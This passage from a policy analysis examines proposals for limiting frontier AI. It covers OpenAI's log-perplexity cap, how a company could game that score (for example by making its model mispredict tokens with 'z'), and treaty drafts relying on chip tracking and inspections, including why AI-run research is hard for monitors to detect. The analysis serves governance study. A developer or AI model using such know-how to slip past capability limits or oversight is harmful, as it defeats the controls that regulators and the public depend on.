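A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to move their researchers and computers to other kinds of training. The limit might still slow them down if Pachocki is right that later methods mostly bring out abilities that pretraining created. But nobody knows how much more ability later methods could bring out of a model at 0.70. A useful standard would need to include tests of the finished model, which Pachocki's phrase "based on perplexity and other measurements" allows.

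A limit on log-perplexity looks better than a limit on computing power. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, argued that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computers more efficiently. If a new method halves the computing needed for a given result, a company can build a much better model while staying under a cap on computing. A log-perplexity limit would prevent this, at least if the improvement came in pretraining.

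Log-perplexity also doesn't directly measure how well a model does what people want. According to Google DeepMind researchers cited by PYMNTS, a low score does not prove that a model is accurate. If most of the pages in a test text repeat a false belief, the model that predicts them best will predict the false belief too. This matters less for a limit on development than for someone who wants medical advice, because a model can be dangerous without being reliable. But because the score doesn't measure specific abilities, an inspector couldn't use it to tell whether a model could break into a power station.

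The lowest possible score is also unknown. Even a perfect model would make errors, because some choices in any text are unpredictable, such as the name a programmer gives a variable. If the lowest possible score on OpenAI's test were 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of what was left. If it were 0.30, the first step would remove only a fifth. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to represent larger gains in intelligence as models approach the lowest possible score, so limits set at equal intervals could become steadily looser.

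Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured its models. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, noting that OpenAI admits to using a small amount of test data. Such an artefact could arise if newer models trained on code that looks more like the test code, because their scores would then improve faster than their general ability. Testing the old and new models on ordinary prose would help settle the matter, and Pachocki thinks such a comparison would be informative.

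### How a company could spoil its own score

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), by Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also objects that developers could game the measure. For example, they say a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z".

A few very bad predictions can distort an average. Suppose one token in 200 contains a "z" and a company makes its model give each of these a probability of about one in 500 million. The negative natural logarithm of that probability is about 20, so these tokens alone add 20/200, or 0.10, to the average. A model that would otherwise score 0.70 would score about 0.80, but it could still write excellent programs and plan research. An inspector who looked at individual tokens would catch this crude trick, but it would be harder to catch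 a company that made its model slightly worse at thousands of unimportant details.

Larsen and colleagues nevertheless found this measure harder to game than a promise to write an adequate safety case, because it is at least a definite number. They analysed a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which developers would not train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing development, and that it could be part of a better scheme.

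Their version has the practical advantage that companies don't need to compare scores, because each one only has to stay at its own current score. An inspector could test a company's new model against its previous one, using the same tokens and the same secret text. But companies that are behind would have to stay behind, which they would probably resent.

### No figure, milestone, inspector or penalty

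OpenAI has not set the main terms of the agreement. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki gave no first limit and no date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Neither OpenAI post includes a penalty for a company that exceeds the limit.

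| | September 2026 standards | November 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule | CAISI, other institutes and industry bodies | Developers, by agreement |
| What triggers it | Conditions for human review and incident reports, still to be written | A log-perplexity score and other evaluations, with no figures yet |
| What a developer must do | Review the research or report the incident | Go no further until monitoring reaches a milestone |
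| Who checks | Whoever each country chooses | OpenAI names nobody |
| What follows a breach | Nothing, unless a country makes it law | OpenAI names no penalty |

The November posts are more specific than September's condition that self-improvement be done "safely", because a developer could pass or fail a monitoring milestone. But the September plan named institutions that could do the testing, and the November posts don't mention them. The two proposals would work better together. The institutes would measure the models and keep the test data, and governments would decide whether to enforce the limit.

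Altman has also suggested setting the limit through the White House accord. He said the companies that signed it had agreed to establish standards and best practices, and that discussing perplexity could further those goals. If they publicly adopted a figure, a company that secretly trained past it might face action for deceiving the public or its investors. Companies that never adopted the figure would not face such action.

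The choice of figure would also determine which developers the limit held back. A limit of 0.70 would restrict OpenAI well before Microsoft, whose published score is 0.819, and give Microsoft time to catch up. This is some evidence of OpenAI's good faith, because a company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose such a limit. But if the figure were 0.60, a developer now at 0.76 could continue at the recent rate for about another year before the limit affected it.

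At that rate, log-perplexity falls by about 0.013 a month. A developer at 0.76 could therefore reach about 0.68 during six months of negotiations, the far end of the range in which Pachocki expects the next set of unknown abilities. An agreement to hold at present scores during the negotiations would prevent this, but OpenAI has not proposed one.

### How other developers have responded

Microsoft has gone furthest, publishing its score and promising to share its progress in pretraining on a common test. Suleyman said Microsoft fully supported OpenAI's "transparency initiative", but the statement Mowshowitz quotes contains no promise to stop at any score.

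Anthropic doesn't appear to have published its scores. According to Mowshowitz, it has said it prefers capability tests but has not named a specific measure to replace log-perplexity. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report on Anthropic includes equivalent figures, though he says he has no private information. He wants Anthropic to release them whether or not it thinks log-perplexity is the right basis for an agreement.

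Securities law may explain part of Anthropic's silence. The company recently sold shares to the public, and Mowshowitz writes that a quiet period restricts what it can say until December 14, 2026. If it published the scores now, investors might ask why they were not in the prospectus. This is a reason to wait before treating its silence as a refusal. But the prospectus says Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", so investors have had no warning that Anthropic might accept a limit.

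Google, Meta and xAI don't seem to have taken a public position by early December. The remark from Google DeepMind's researchers about accuracy doesn't address whether Google would stop. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* also questions whether the developers of open models would accept a cap. Anyone could calculate an open model's score if its developer released the pretrained version, but by then people would have downloaded it, and nobody could recall a model that had passed the limit.

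## Treaty proposals that would bind states

Several proposals for binding agreements between states specify inspectors and penalties, which OpenAI's November posts do not. The most detailed proposal would stop frontier development altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted its fifteen articles for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks until someone had worked out how to do it safely, which might take decades.

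Less drastic proposals would let development continue under international inspection, or use trade to make countries regulate their own companies. All of them rely heavily on keeping track of chips or computing power. This tracking works fairly well for large training runs but much less well for AI that does research.

### A cap on training

MIRI's draft limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, that a developer may use to train a model.

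| Training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 operations | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| Above 10^23 operations of further training on a model older than the treaty | Forbidden |

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit. People could keep using such models but could not train larger ones.

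Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and computing power is easier to count in advance.

A fixed cap on computing becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. Some inventions cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress.

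The draft therefore also bans research into better general training methods. It restricts the design of more efficient AI chips and ways of spreading training across many small sites, since both would make cheating easier.

### Looking for hidden chips

Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A developer with 16 would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations. Larger clusters are much faster but easier to find.

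| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Deadline for registering the cluster | Would satellites help to find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | No |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | No |

Governments would depend on sales records, informants and searches to find the smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for 1,000 hidden clusters of 100 chips, each of which could reach the main limit in four months.

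A country that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection. The other country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. The draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so inspecting 200 suspicious buildings in one country would take ten years. Officials could search vehicles leaving the site during the 24 hours, which would make it hard to remove chips, but a developer could still delete files.

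A bigger weakness is that every challenge inspection needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries verify compliance themselves with satellites and spies, and refusing an inspection would look suspicious.

### When AI does the forbidden research

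MIRI's draft treaty would require governments to stop companies from significantly improving general training methods, whether people or AI did the work. OpenAI's restriction on self-improvement applies only when no person directs, reviews or approves the work.

The treaty would forbid a great deal of ordinary computer science, and officials would have to decide where the ban ended. The draft permits research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. But if a hospital's researchers found a way to train a tumour detector with half the usual data, and the method also worked for language models, they would presumably have to report it to the authorities as an inadvertent discovery instead of publishing it.

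The ban is harder to enforce when AI does the research. Inspectors would mainly need to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Training requires much faster connections between chips, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing existing models to run. But an AI agent inventing a better training method is itself an existing model being run, and its power use and network traffic might look much like those of a chatbot answering customers.

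Scher and colleagues were aware of this problem, but in August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for it to matter much. They warned that if models could substantially automate AI development, a treaty would need more invasive controls on how people used those models. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed by October 2026, largely because of AI, suggests that models have reached that point or are close to it. Governments that adopted the draft now would probably have to monitor people's requests to models, and requests between agents, in every large data centre.

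Some physical evidence would remain, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a workshop paper that discusses MIRI's draft, lists this need among the factors that matter for verification. But the tests can be small. With 16 unmonitored H100s, a group could run about 500 experiments a year, each using 10^21 operations, a tenth of the amount that would require approval. Some of the results wouldn't hold for larger models, and the group would have to guess which ones.

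Researchers might be easier to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 work at the top companies, and cite the head of an Amazon laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget for a frontier model. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and an offer of asylum. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds sting operations and automated code reviews.

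Automation weakens these methods too, and a project close to full automation would be the hardest to catch. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If the project needs 150 people, the chance that somebody reports it within a year is about 95 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the project needs only ten people, the chance falls to 18 per cent.

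### Sanctions, sabotage and air strikes

If a country broke MIRI's treaty, the others would normally start with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, the draft allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Countries that never joined could also be targets. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was trying to prevent and what would make it stop, and members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack.

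Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but China and the United States both have them. Neither seems likely to tolerate a strike by the other on one of its data centres just because a treaty it had signed allowed it.

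Scher and colleagues reply that an explicit threat deters cheating and that written conditions make abuse less likely. They are probably right about smaller countries. Between the two leading countries, the treaty would depend mostly on each government believing that superintelligence would destroy its own country too, since a government that believed this would have little reason to cheat.

A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues therefore mention a stronger option, switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips.

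### Inspectors, certificates and chip sales

In 2023, OpenAI argued that stopping the creation of superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. MIRI's draft, which includes chip tracking and interviews, comes fairly close to such a regime. OpenAI preferred an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). This authority would test whether projects above a threshold of capability or computing power met safety standards, and could restrict how widely companies deployed their systems. Developers below the threshold would need no licence or audit. OpenAI gave no figure for the threshold and named no penalty for states that kept inspectors out.

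The IAEA is an awkward model for AI inspections. Under the NPT, it verifies the declarations only of countries without nuclear weapons, whereas AI inspectors would mainly need access to the countries furthest ahead in AI. The IAEA also refers violations to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point to both difficulties in *International Governance of Civilian AI* and would leave company inspections mostly to national regulators.

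The proposed International AI Organization would certify countries rather than companies, much as American aviation officials rate foreign regulators. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified ones or to sell them advanced chips. In the stricter version, a country would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Violators would then be punished by default, whereas governments normally have to decide to punish each one, and each government would rather leave it to the others. But if a large market such as the United States left, other countries might follow.

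An import ban would be hard to apply to ordinary goods. If a carmaker used an uncertified model to design its brakes, a customs officer couldn't tell by looking at the car. The scheme also excludes AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would put more weight on chips. He describes four institutions:

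1. National rules for the largest training runs, starting at about 10^26 operations. Developers might eventually need approval both before training and before release.
2. An International AI Agency, which would align these rules, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI.
3. A Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards.
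4. A joint project in which the United States, its allies and AI companies would carry out the largest training runs together.

Losing access to chips would hurt a country because they go out of date too quickly for it to stay at the frontier by stockpiling them. Inspectors could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply, which would arrive late if smugglers had moved the chip far away. Some chips might stop working without regular permission from abroad.

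None of this would reveal what an AI agent was working on. Belfield also concedes that the case for his plan would be much weaker if progress depended less on ever larger training runs, for example because of significantly better algorithms. Automated research could well produce such algorithms.

| | Scher and colleagues | OpenAI, 2023 | Trager and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule | A council, at first the US and China | An international authority | An international organisation, with national regulators | National governments, then an international agency |
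| What triggers it | Training above 10^22 operations, more than 16 H100s, or restricted research | A level of capability or computing, with no figure | Training above a level such as 10^24 operations | Training above about 10^26 operations |
| Who checks | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | International inspectors | National regulators, whose countries need a certificate | National regulators and the agency |
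| What follows a breach | Sanctions, sabotage or military strikes | Limits on deployment | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | Loss of advanced chips |

MIRI's draft is the only one of the four that would clearly forbid self-improvement. The others could add a rule about it to their standards, but their inspectors would have the same trouble seeing what a model was doing. National regulators might be best able to see this, because they can demand a company's internal records. A foreign inspector who read those records would also learn how to build the company's models. Trager and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements and small teams, which the IAEA uses to protect intelligence its members share, but they expect leading states to withhold some information anyway.

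### Power, delay and political support

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could amend the treaty for everyone if they agreed. Scher and colleagues defend this because it reflects who has power over AI, and say a small council can change the rules quickly. The council could also admit more members later. Other governments might still refuse to sign a treaty that two countries could rewrite without them.

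Tracking researchers and chips would also give officials powers they could abuse at home. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, a far more dangerous concentration of power. How persuasive this is depends largely on whether the reader expects superintelligence soon.

Belfield's joint project would also concentrate power, although he considers it more legitimate than a project run by a large company or a single state. It would end the race among American laboratories, so a pause would no longer give the lead to a domestic rival. But officials who had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the project might be reluctant to pause it.

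Negotiations would probably be slow. The IAEA agreed on its model for inspections only thirteen years after its founding, and Belfield thinks the institutions he proposes may take years or decades to build. Trager and colleagues hoped that countries, perhaps starting with a small group, could agree on the structure of their proposed organisation within six months of a summit, but three years later it doesn't exist. Delay would make MIRI's plan harder to carry out, because more chips would be in circulation and more governments might have secret data centres.

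Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, since nobody would accept even a 10 per cent chance of extinction. A leader could agree that such a risk is unacceptable and still think the real chance was far lower. Trump's rejection of "globalist regulation" also makes an early agreement unlikely. Belfield expected his agency would probably have to start without China, because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to chip export controls and Western fears of espionage.

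### Whether voluntary standards lead to a treaty

One argument for OpenAI's approach is that governments can't agree on a limit until they can measure what they are limiting. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap those tests at 150 kilotons. The IAEA began with limited safeguards for research and small power reactors, and the NPT later restricted exports of nuclear material to countries that didn't comply with IAEA safeguards.

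Belfield expects AI rules to develop similarly. Safety institutes would agree on how to run a test, governments would put the method into their national rules, and an agency would eventually monitor compliance. Scher and colleagues also sketch a path from voluntary transparency to confidential annual disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and only then to binding limits.

OpenAI's standards could supply part of what a treaty limiting self-improvement needs. Such a treaty would require an agreed measure of how much research AI does, and shared incident reports might persuade governments to negotiate one. But a company's own test score may not satisfy a rival government, even if an ally would accept it. A government that expects cheating will want to know whether the company tested its best model and where the rest of its chips are. OpenAI's standards cover measurement, human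 oversight and incidents, but not chip tracking.

Voluntary standards might also reduce the pressure for a treaty. After a frightening incident, a government that had joined a standards network could tell voters it had already acted, and companies could argue that inspections would duplicate their work. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, offers some support for this worry. Its members exchange information under non-binding measures, but it still has no inspectors. Negotiators tried to add verification in the 1990s. The American drug industry, fearing it would lose trade secrets, lobbied against it, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The industry might have done the same without any voluntary measures, so this is weak evidence that those measures caused the failure.

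In 2023, OpenAI described voluntary action by companies as the first step towards an inspecting agency and national rules as the second. By September 2026 it was still asking for voluntary action and national rules, but press accounts of its international plan mention no inspecting agency. OpenAI may have decided that governments would never accept one. Still, three years of voluntary commitments had not brought the company's proposals any closer to a treaty.

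Standards can only replace a treaty that governments might otherwise have signed, and in late 2026 no such treaty is within reach. Abandoning the standards would probably leave nothing in their place. The danger that standards will replace a treaty seems greater after a serious accident, when leaders might briefly accept binding limits and look for something they could adopt at once. If only a scale for reporting incidents were ready, they might settle for that.

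Work on verification now would make a treaty easier to reach later. Scher and colleagues think that reliable ways to monitor chips remotely may need another two to five years of development. Belfield's registry of advanced chips could start with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft. Remote monitoring and the registry could both begin as voluntary standards. Governments could also agree now that they must meet if automated research reaches a certain measured level, as the Finnish and Norwegian leaders suggested for other capabilities. Talks on binding limits then wouldn't have to wait for an accident.
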